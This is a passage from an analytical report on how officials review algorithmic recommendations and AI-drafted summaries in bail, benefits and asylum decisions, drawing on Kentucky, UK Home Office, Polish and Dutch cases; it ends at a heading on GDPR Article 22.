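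In this respect, benefit decisions are more like sentencing than bail. The law may require an official to consider whether the van driver can work now, whether she has tried to retrain, and whether a refusal would leave her children without support. An authority should therefore decide which aims officials may pursue before it judges their overrides.

Officials may also overrule advice to avoid blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky law to separate this motive from disagreement about risk. Judges there could already learn whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the state also recommended that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change, but the recommendation increased the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for people just below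 the cut-off for high risk.

Before the law required judges to consider the risk levels, some may have ignored them, so Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a score that these people were low risk, yet the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. If this is right, judges made some of the earlier harsh decisions because they feared a visible mistake rather than because they had doubts about the defendant.

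Kentucky judges rejected much of the advice. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent.

### Overrides that treat groups unequally

The Kentucky recommendation was the same for all defendants with the same score, but its effect differed by race. In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimated that it raised the share of white defendants released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points and the share of Black defendants by 9.4 points. Both groups started at about 30 per cent. The 2025 version drops the section on race, so these figures are less settled than the main result.

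Some judges may have read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. But Albright's analysis suggests that most of the racial gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the lenient advice less often for everyone. About three quarters of the gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences in how judges generally responded to the recommendations.

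Overrides can put a group at a disadvantage even if each official treats its members the same as everyone else in her caseload. Suppose officials in a city office reject half of the recommendations to grant a benefit, and those in a rural office reject a tenth. If migrants are more likely than other claimants to live in the city, they will be refused more often than others with the same scores. Auditors could find this disparity by comparing offices, but not by checking each official separately.

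In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave several hundred online workers short descriptions of real defendants, including their race, and asked how likely each person was to miss court or be arrested again. Participants who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse ones than the score alone. The score raised participants' estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones, and when participants departed from the score, they more often went above it for Black defendants.

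Green and Chen's later experiments covered loans as well as bail and tested several ways of presenting the advice, including explanations, feedback and asking people for their own prediction first. Some of these made predictions more accurate. But none of them enabled participants to judge reliably how accurate the score or their own predictions were, or to rely on the score more when it was better, and the bias remained. The participants were not trained officials and their decisions affected no one, so the effects may not be the same size in real cases. But the Kentucky records suggest that experience and real consequences do not make people use scores evenly.

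### Officials who set predictions aside

Evidence from administration is thinner, and much of it comes from interviews. Thea Snow, in *From Satisficing to Artificing* (2021), asked front-line public employees how they used algorithmic decision tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring it was less common, and simply deferring to it was rare. People's use of a tool seemed to depend on whether they understood it, saw value in it, got the output they expected and could modify it, and on how highly they thought of human judgement.

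In later experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were also much more willing to rely on an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. But researchers cannot tell from interviews whether such adjustments improve decisions. Nearly all the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, including those who did worse than chance, could have described their work as combining the tool with their own judgement.

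*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (2009), by Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner, reports a randomised trial in Swiss employment offices. A statistical system predicted how each unemployed person would fare after each available programme, such as a language or computer course, and suggested the best one. Half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices, chosen at random, received these predictions. They kept full discretion over the choice of programme and largely ignored the system.

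The trial cannot show whether the advice was sound, so it may be wrong to call the caseworkers' response algorithm aversion. So few of them acted on the advice that their clients' later employment is almost no evidence of how well the suggested programmes would have worked. Behncke and colleagues conclude that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to follow such a system. Those incentives would be a good idea only if the system's predictions were better than the caseworkers' choices.

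In *What Is the Value Added by Caseworkers?* (2007), Lechner and Jeffrey Smith found that Swiss caseworkers did a poor job of placing unemployed people in the programmes most likely to get them work. They suggested that the caseworkers may have lacked the knowledge to choose well, wanted to give the most expensive help to the people worst off, or had to fill places because of federal quotas. Better predictions of who would gain most from a programme would help with a lack of knowledge, but they would not remove the quotas or be useful to a caseworker who wants to help the worst off first.

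Albright cites David Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose officers decide whether to detain migrants. Release rates fell by half after the agency's risk tool was changed so that it no longer recommended release. The agency changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the missing recommendations alone. Still, these officers were clearly not ignoring their tool as the Swiss caseworkers did. A recommendation to release someone may protect an officer from blame if the release goes wrong, whereas a caseworker has little blame to fear for picking the wrong computer course.

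### What limits on overrides would cost

If most overrides make decisions worse, forbidding them can improve decisions on average, as the bail results show. But a ban harms people whose circumstances the data do not capture. If 40 of every 100 claims that officials grant against the system's advice come from people entitled to the benefit, a ban would reduce the number of errors but leave those 40, including the van driver with the failed operation, without money they are owed. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the ban would do more harm than good.

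It would be better to restrict only the officials who override badly, but they are hard to identify. The bail judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second, so skill was real and fairly stable. Yet even with hundreds of cases each, the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to act on. Counting overrides would not have helped either, since the best judges overrode the algorithm as often as the rest. In hiring, frequent overrides do seem to signal worse decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li in which managers who often overrode a job test ended up with worse employees. An authority would need to check which pattern its own officials follow before treating a high override rate as a warning.

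Softer limits can also discourage sound overrides. An authority might require a written reason or a supervisor's signature, as Allegheny County did for flagged referrals. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who treats a recommendation as the default and faces a penalty for departing from it. In a benefits office, a form that takes twenty minutes adds to that penalty for every override. The form is meant to deter an official who vaguely dislikes the score, but it may also deter one who has noticed a problem that would take an hour to document. It works best if the official has to state the fact that the system lacked. An entry such as "Operation failed in March, see surgeon's letter" takes a minute to write, and a colleague can check it.

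Strict limits on overrides make most sense where the law sets one measurable aim, overrides usually fail when judged by outcomes, and officials know little beyond what the system already uses. Bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city came close to meeting these conditions. Disability benefit decisions seldom do, because eligibility legally depends on more than future recovery and a conversation with the claimant can reveal facts that are not in any database.

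An authority can also set different rules for overrides that grant a claim and overrides that refuse one. It can learn from mistaken grants when it reassesses the claimants, but it discovers a mistaken refusal only if the claimant appeals. The case for requiring a second opinion is therefore stronger when an official wants to refuse a claim against the system's advice than when an official wants to grant one, even if officials are equally accurate in both.

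## When the system summarises the file or drafts the decision

To overrule a score, an official usually needs a fact that the score leaves out, and she often finds it in the file. If a language model summarises the file, she may read only the summary. A false statement in it may make her suspicious, but if it omits a surgeon's letter, it reads as if the letter had never been in the file.

Her checks will therefore find some errors much more often than others. Suppose she opens the full file for 80 of every 100 summaries that contain a visible contradiction, such as a recovery that predates the injury, but for only 20 of every 100 that look normal. If a summary omits an important letter but otherwise looks normal, she has only a one in five chance of opening the file. She can catch more omissions only by opening more files without a particular reason, which uses up the time the summaries were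 meant to save.

### One claim from the file to the letter

Suppose the van driver's file has 60 pages. In a letter on page 12, her doctor writes that she had surgery in March and should recover. On page 43, her surgeon reports that the operation failed. The system writes a one-page summary that includes the first letter and omits the second. It then drafts a refusal from the summary, on the ground that she is recovering. The official compares the draft with the summary, finds that they agree and approves it.

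Errors can enter such a claim at several points:

| Step | Possible error | Who could catch it before the letter goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Interview note | An official types that she can sit for three hours, but she said thirty minutes | The claimant, if the authority lets her check the note |
| Summary | The surgeon's letter is missing | An official who reads the file, or the claimant if she sees the summary |
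| Summary | It has her returning to work in May, when she only hoped to | An official who checks her earnings or the original page |
| Draft reasons | The draft cites a medical report that does not exist | An official who looks for the report |
| Approval | The refusal depends on the omission | A second official, if he opens the file |

Comparing the draft with the summary could not have exposed the omission, because the system wrote the draft from the summary. A supervisor who receives only those two documents will also miss it.

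A draft can also make missing evidence harder to notice. Officials who write their own reasons have to find evidence for each one, and may discover that there is none. If they start from a well-written refusal, they may assume that the evidence is there. But the written reasons give the claimant a chance to catch the error. If the letter says she is recovering, she can tell that the authority has overlooked the surgeon's report.

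Officials sometimes use language models for drafting without permission. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by Britain's chief inspector of borders and immigration, John Tuckett, reports that staff at the Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews. Managers told inspectors that they had dealt with these cases. In a survey of 252 officials, 38 had used AI tools other than the department's two approved ones.

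An invented source can go unnoticed until a case reaches court. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. It is unclear which tool, if any, produced the document.

### The Home Office pilots

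One of the Home Office's two approved tools summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. The department tested both between May and December 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
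|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The time savings come from logs that officials filled in themselves, and the department chose offices that were available rather than representative ones.

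Technical specialists read every interview summary before officials saw it. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. Quality reviewers then checked a sample of decisions and found similar proportions satisfactory with and without the tool. This result applies only to summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so the pilot did not show what officials do with flawed ones. To find out, the department would have had to give officials both sound and flawed summaries of cases with known facts.

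The finding on quality is also imprecise. The evaluation does not report the sample size, but even if reviewers had checked every logged case (334 and 95) and found about half the decisions satisfactory, chance alone could have produced a difference of 11 percentage points. The tool could therefore have made decisions noticeably better or worse without the difference being detectable in the pilot.

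None of the 11 officials interviewed about the summaries felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence because people don't always know what influenced them. Their memories can also be wrong, as when the pilots in the earlier flight experiments remembered indications that had never appeared.

Of the 60 first-phase users, 26 answered the survey. Of these, 77 per cent felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent felt that it contained the right amount of information. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source. Some interviewees said this was why they saved little time. The policy search tool did give references, and officials had to open the full country note before relying on it. Users found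 the information and references sufficient for 82 per cent of their queries.

### Errors after the rollout

The policy search tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summarising tool went live on 27 April 2026. The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group investigated both tools over six months, using parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. In October 2026 it published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o and calls on the department to suspend both tools.

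Home Office specialists checked the accuracy of 203 summaries between April and July. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22 per cent failed a first assessment. Specialists examined 56 summaries at a second stage, and 30 of those failed, or 15 per cent of the original sample. Open Rights Group considers both percentages significantly higher than the 9 per cent in the pilot. If the 203 summaries were chosen at random, the share of all summaries that would fail at the second stage is probably between 10 and 20 per cent.

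But the specialists used a different test from the one in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's explanation that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not fail it. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The newer failure rate may therefore undercount omissions, the errors that officials are least likely to notice. Illingworth also reports 139 passes and 45 failures in the first assessment, which leaves 19 of the 203 summaries unaccounted for.

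Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries. That percentage is based on an estimated 70,000 cases over four months, not a count of summaries, so the true share could be higher. The share hardly matters for estimating the error rate, because a random sample of 203 gives about as precise an estimate for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000.

Screening matters a great deal to claimants. In the pilot, specialists stopped the summaries they found faulty before officials saw them. If 15 per cent of summaries are unfit and nobody screens them, 150 of every 1,000 reach an official unfit for use. Yet Illingworth found that the inbox for reporting bad summaries received only seven reports in four months. That small number is not evidence that errors were rare. Some officials may have noticed errors and corrected for them without reporting them.

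Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools save time. From April 2026, the average number of first asylum decisions per month was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer. These figures don't show that the tools slowed anyone down, because there were also fewer claims to decide. According to Bot Mutiny, the number of people waiting for a first decision had halved in the year to June. But the figures don't confirm the saving of an hour per case that the two pilots together suggested.

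### Whether officials still read the transcript

The department replies that trained caseworkers make the decisions. A spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and that the department monitors performance and will publish updated evaluations. In *Asylum*, an answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible stated that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris, 2026). Quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted.

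If officials read everything, they may catch an omission. But the pilot's 23-minute saving was in the time they spent reviewing transcripts. Since this was a 32 per cent saving, the average must have fallen from about 72 minutes to 49. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record.

That goes slightly too far, because people can read a long document faster once they know its outline. Some officials may also need only a reminder of the interview. In Tuckett's survey, 73 per cent said they always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the same official apparently conducts the interview and decides the claim. Such an official might notice a missing answer from memory. But the average saving doesn't show whether officials read the transcripts faster or skipped parts.

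The claimant is most likely to notice that an important answer is missing. She may correct the record of her interview but does not see the summary, and Norris confirmed in another answer that the department gives claimants no details of the tools it uses. According to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group and quoted by Electronic Immigration Network, both tools "create new text" rather than simply organising the source material. Letting the claimant check the summary would take time, but it would add a reader who knows what she said.

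Outsiders have had little success checking the department's evidence. In June 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the department could withhold information about how it had evaluated the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Norris said in April that specialist testing of the policy search tool was continuing, but it had stopped by August. Tuckett found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". In the inspectors' survey, 138 officials rated the accuracy and relevance of their AI tools, with 52 per cent positive and 15 per cent negative. But only six respondents had used the interview summaries, because the survey took place in July 2025, between the pilot and the rollout.

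### Veterans' claims and child protection notes

The US Department of Veterans Affairs handles disability claims that resemble the van driver's. In *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reports the officials' assurance that people will keep processing these claims. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress, said that some employees had reported incorrect information from the department's claims-processing technologies. Keeping human processors does not address this complaint, because they can still approve decisions based on wrong information. But Budzinski's account is second-hand and cannot establish how common the errors were, whether employees corrected them, or whether language models were responsible.

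*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on what a model can find in long files. The researchers worked with a large Canadian child protection agency that was concerned about staying involved with some families for too long. Each family has a plan with goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.1, to identify case notes relevant to these goals, and compared its answers with their own labels. They could run the model locally to protect sensitive data.

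Moon and colleagues conclude that such tools could alert caseworkers to progress and to gaps in their work. But the tools missed developments that take social work training to recognise, which are the ones practitioners would have wanted help with. For example, a model might easily find the note that a father attended a course, but a caseworker has to judge whether his behaviour at home has changed. Llama 3.1 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the technical result may already be out of date. The study tested what the models could find in the notes, not whether caseworkers make better decisions with the models' help.

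### Long files and stronger models

A fair comparison sets these tools against real officials, who overlook and forget things. In the year to October 2025, before the Home Office introduced the interview summaries for everyone, inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of sampled asylum decisions met the department's quality standard. Another 40 per cent fell short although the outcome was probably right, and in the remaining 6 per cent the outcome was probably wrong or the official had made a serious error in an area such as safeguarding. Inspectors who read case files found that officials had recorded and assessed relevant facts poorly. Moon and colleagues likewise cite research in which caseworkers struggled to find the main issues in dense notes.

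Even a summary with frequent omissions could help. Suppose that each of 100 long files contains an important fact, which officials reading the file alone overlook in 20 cases and summaries omit in 15. If an official reads both the file and the summary, and the two sets of omissions are unrelated, she will miss the fact in only 3 cases. If she relies on the summary and opens the file so rarely that she catches only a tenth of the summary's omissions, she will miss it in 13 or 14. That is still better than 20, but it loses most of the possible gain. If summaries omit the fact more often than officials used to overlook it, relying on them makes decisions worse.

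Officials could also use the time saved to gather better evidence. More than 80 per cent of officials told inspectors that the two hours allowed for an asylum interview were too short, and inspectors found cases in which officials had asked applicants to limit their answers. An extra 23 minutes of questions might bring out a fact that would otherwise be missing from the transcript, and so from any summary of it. The pilot evaluation does not report how officials used the time they saved.

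The Home Office's error rates are not a good guide to what the best models can do, either. The summarising tool was already using an old model when it went live, and WIRED describes both tools as built on GPT-4, which OpenAI plans to retire in January 2027. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but perhaps not fewer of every kind. When Illingworth tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, the false statements found in earlier tests had gone, but the omissions remained. That test was informal and covered a different task, but if asylum summaries improve in the same way, officials will see fewer false statements that make them suspicious, while important facts may still be missing. The department would need to check a new sample after changing models, and to count a serious omission as a failure.

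## How workload and responsibility shape review

An official who knows that a summary may omit a surgeon's letter still needs time to open the file. If her manager expects more decisions a day than she can make while reading every file, she has to approve some without reading the file, however sceptical she is of the system. So review can become routine approval even if no official has automation bias.

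### What careful review costs an official

Suppose an official works 450 minutes a day. She needs 5 minutes to approve a recommendation on the strength of a summary, and 25 minutes if she reads the file first. The number of files she can read then depends on how many claims she has to decide:

| Claims to decide per day | Files she has time to read | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 50% |
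| 45 | 11 | 24% |
| 60 | 7 | 12% |
| 90 | 0 | 0% |

Her opinion of the system is the same in every row, but a manager who saw only how often she agreed with it might conclude from the lower rows that the system had become more accurate.

Extra paperwork makes this worse. Suppose she also has to spend 20 minutes justifying each override. With a target of 60 claims, she has time to read seven files if she overrides none of them. If she finds two errors, the justifications take 40 minutes, and she can read only five. Each error she finds leaves her less time to check other files, unless she misses her target.

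She also has to consider what happens to her afterwards. Suppose the system recommends refusing the van driver's claim:

| | The recommendation was right | The recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The official follows it | Nobody asks about the decision | The claimant may appeal, but the official can point to the system |
| The official overrides it | A mistaken payment has the official's name on it | The claimant gets her money, and the official gets no credit |

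An official who cared only about her own position would follow the recommendation even if she were 90 per cent sure it was wrong, because an override could harm her and would never benefit her. Most officials also care about claimants, so they would probably act on an obvious injustice. They would be less likely to act on a moderate doubt, and nobody would find out that they had one. The incentive can also favour lenient decisions. In Kentucky, a recommendation to release defendants seems to have protected judges who wanted to be lenient.

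Officials may also feel less responsible for a decision when a system contributes to it. In a survey experiment with 190 traffic police officers, the use of AI made them feel less accountable, apparently because they felt they had less discretion. The experiment did not measure how carefully officers checked decisions, but officials who think they have little say in an outcome have less reason to spend time reviewing it.

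### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

In 2014 the Polish labour ministry introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the system scored answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor at the job centre entered the other 16 during an interview. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Those in profile III, about a third of the unemployed, could apply for very little. According to the Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016), 38 per cent of local offices offered no programme for them.

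Counsellors had the final say on a profile. According to the ministry's figures, they changed it in 0.58 per cent of cases, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once. Both figures can be true because in 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. If a counsellor profiled all of them, a rate of 0.58 per cent would mean one or two changes. Many counsellors were therefore willing to overrule the system but hardly ever did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives the rate as just under 1 in 100. The ministry's figure dates from 2015, and a later estimate puts corrections below 4 per cent, so the rate may have risen or the two counts may differ in what they include.

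Counsellors had little time for each interview. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, studied the system for a 2015 report, using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. One understaffed office it studied, which processed 60 to 70 people a day, estimated about seven minutes per interview. Counsellors often held the interviews in rooms they shared with colleagues, where people might not want to mention an illness or a prison sentence.

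Counsellors could accept a profile without giving a reason, but they had to type a justification to change one. When they made a change, the software displayed a green message warning that all changes were recorded, and the ministry could then inspect them. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

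Instructions to staff may also have influenced which errors they looked for. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers, and the Panoptykon Foundation found written instructions for staff to treat unemployed people with "limited trust". A counsellor who followed this advice would have looked more for dishonesty than for scoring mistakes.

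People in profile III also required less work, which gave counsellors another reason to leave them there. In one office, counsellors saw them as rarely as twice a year, compared with up to once a week for people in profile II. One counsellor called not having to take care of them a big plus. Offices that got more people into work also received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. If a counsellor moved someone from profile III to profile II, she might gain a weekly appointment with a person who was unlikely to find a job. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska do not show that counsellors left wrong profiles unchanged for this reason, but doing so would have been in their interest.

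The override rate understates how much counsellors influenced the results, because they could also affect a profile through the answers they entered. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person if the main problem was the lack of an address. Others asked further questions until they found a problem that was on the list, or made sure a homeless person was placed in profile III whatever the score. Counsellors also had to decide how to record a person who would commute for three hours a day, but only for a good wage.

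These choices left no trace that a supervisor could check. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the possible answers from the unemployed person, who could not see what the counsellor had entered and had no right to appeal against the profile. A later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found that counsellors were reluctant to override the system even though they were critical of it, and sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it. *Profiling the unemployed* (Niklas) reports that many clerks treated the computer's result as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to what the person wanted.

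There is good reason to doubt that the profiles were accurate, so the low number of overrides is not reassuring. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, conclude that the system used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and relied on a formula that its designers had fitted to their own assumptions. The designers wanted about 60 per cent of people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others, but Niklas reports that 2 per cent were in profile I and 33 per cent in profile III. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The national audit office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The government abolished it in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which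 data the system could use.

The explanations for the low override rate come mainly from interviews and documents. No office seems to have tested whether counsellors would change more profiles without the written justification or without the warning, so the effect of each is unknown. The research also comes from a small group of authors, several of whom worked with Panoptykon, which campaigned against the system. But the most important figures, on overrides, interview times and caseloads, come from the ministry.

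### Why the same official may check well in one office and badly in another

Research on why people rely too much on automated systems has concentrated on the limits of human thinking. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025, *Journal of European Social Policy*) uses the Polish case to examine the conditions in which front-line staff work. It identifies four types of factor that affect how well staff can oversee a system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

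Polish job centres illustrate most of these factors. The ministry wanted uniform decisions but gave counsellors the final say, so its policy left them unsure how often to use it. The caseload was an organisational problem, and the green warning was part of the technology. Professionalism may matter because a counsellor who is confident in her own assessment can compare it with the computer's. These factors can interact. Removing the warning would not help a counsellor who has four minutes for an interview, and giving her twenty might not help if her supervisor treats every change as suspicious.

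The framework comes from one simple, rule-based system in one country. It is a useful list of things to look for in another authority, but it doesn't show how much each matters.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can claim an allowance, which the tax authority used to pay in advance and check later. Between about 2005 and 2019, the authority wrongly accused many thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay far more than was fair. Some families lost their homes. Officials took part throughout, so the scandal is a good test of what human involvement achieves.

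From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality, recorded as Dutch or not Dutch, as one of the model's risk indicators. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why a score was high. They therefore did not know that an applicant's nationality might have contributed to the score, and so could not disregard that factor.

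The model was only one route to an investigation. The best-known group of parents came under suspicion because they used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, which a fraud team was investigating. In 2014 the tax authority stopped their allowances without establishing that each family had done something wrong. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 of these families in 2017.

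Once an investigation began, officials applied a harsh "all or nothing" rule. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs had to repay the entire allowance. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents can prove they paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate approach would recognise costs of €11,500 and reduce the allowance to about €9,580, so the parents would owe roughly €420. The tax authority instead demanded the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

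Under that reading, an official who saw from the file that the parents had made an honest mistake could do little for them, because the law had no general hardship clause that would have let her reduce the debt. Her employer also had reasons to want a strict result. Politicians had demanded tougher checks after a 2013 scandal over organised benefit fraud. Accepting a family's explanation would also have recovered no money, and Amnesty describes an expectation that the fight against fraud would recover enough to cover its own costs.

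At least one official recognised the injustice. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted unlawfully towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. She had the competence and information to find the error but lacked the power to correct it, and the authority did not follow her advice. The memo became public only in 2020.

The official inquiries mostly blamed institutions. An advisory committee chaired by the former minister Piet Hein Donner found in 2019 that the tax authority had treated the Eindhoven parents with "institutional bias". In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts, and led to the government's resignation. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 again found failures in all three branches of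 the state.

The scandal does not show how much harm the risk model caused by itself, because the all-or-nothing rule also ruined parents whom people had selected, as in Eindhoven, and would have done so even if the model had never used nationality. But the model determined which other families faced the rule, and the officials reviewing their applications could not see why it had selected them or soften the consequences. Giving officials more time for each file would not have solved either problem.

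### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failures despite having had little control. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the people responsible for it.

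One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing, with unreliable speed readings. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on these rather than on a design that left them to take over in such difficult conditions.

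An official who approves the van driver's refusal in five minutes could be in a similar position. Her name is on the decision, so the authority can say that a person considered it. Green (2022) makes the related argument that policies requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms cause.

An official is usually safer following the system, as noted earlier, because most wrongful refusals never attract attention. In an ordinary week, she is more likely to have to explain an override or a missed target. People ask who signed only after a public failure, which is rare. That risk is too remote to make her check more files today, but she could still lose her job if such a failure occurs.

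Elish's argument rests on a few well-documented accidents, so it describes a pattern without showing how common it is. The Dutch inquiries did not follow that pattern, since they looked beyond the officials who handled the files, but they began only after years of pressure from parents, journalists and members of parliament. A single wrongful refusal would be unlikely to lead to an inquiry, and the easiest explanation would be an official's mistake.

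### Loss of skill

Officials who mainly approve a system's recommendations may also become less able to judge cases themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves people to take over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than routine work, but it also removes the practice that maintains that skill.

Some of the best measurements come from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It also concerned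 a visual skill that doctors practise many times a week, and it is hard to know whether an official's ability to assess a medical file would decline in the same way.

An authority can also lose skill through its staffing decisions. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, recounts Virginia Eubanks's study of one such case in Indiana. Experienced caseworkers had interviewed applicants for food aid and public health insurance, but the state replaced these interviews with online forms and a call centre. The new call-centre staff faced millions of pages of documents and complicated cases that they did not know how to assess. Refusals rose by 50 per cent. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left, so the state lost still more experience.

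The rise in refusals does not show how many were wrong, and the programme changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of automation. But the case illustrates a danger for an authority that cuts staff because a new system appears to save time. If the people who leave are the ones who knew how to decide claims without the system, their successors may have nothing to compare its recommendations with. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, also notes that new systems often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities.

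### Too few people to check

At a summit in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said the department lacked the staff to keep a human in the loop: "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He proposed letting AI tools do the work and report back to staff, while giving the tools as few access rights as possible and continuously monitoring both the tools and the networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and wanted to keep people in the loop.

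Rojas was discussing AI tools in general from a computer security viewpoint, not officials who check benefit claims. The proposed monitoring could reveal that a tool had opened a database it was not supposed to use, but would not reveal that a refusal had overlooked the surgeon's letter.

A benefits office has the same resource problem, however. If an authority cuts a third of its officials and the number of claims stays the same, an official who used to decide 30 claims a day has to decide 45. The official in the example at the start of this section would then have time to read about a quarter of her files instead of half. The authority could still truthfully report that an official had approved every decision.

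## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Whether an official's approval satisfies the law depends partly on whether she had the authority, knowledge, information and time to change the outcome. It may also depend on whether she considered the claim. One official might have half an hour for the van driver's claim and the power to change the outcome, but approve the refusal without reading the claim. Another might read all 60 pages but be unable to change the outcome because her manager has ordered her to follow the score. Legal rules differ in how they treat these two officials.

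### Article 22 of the GDPR

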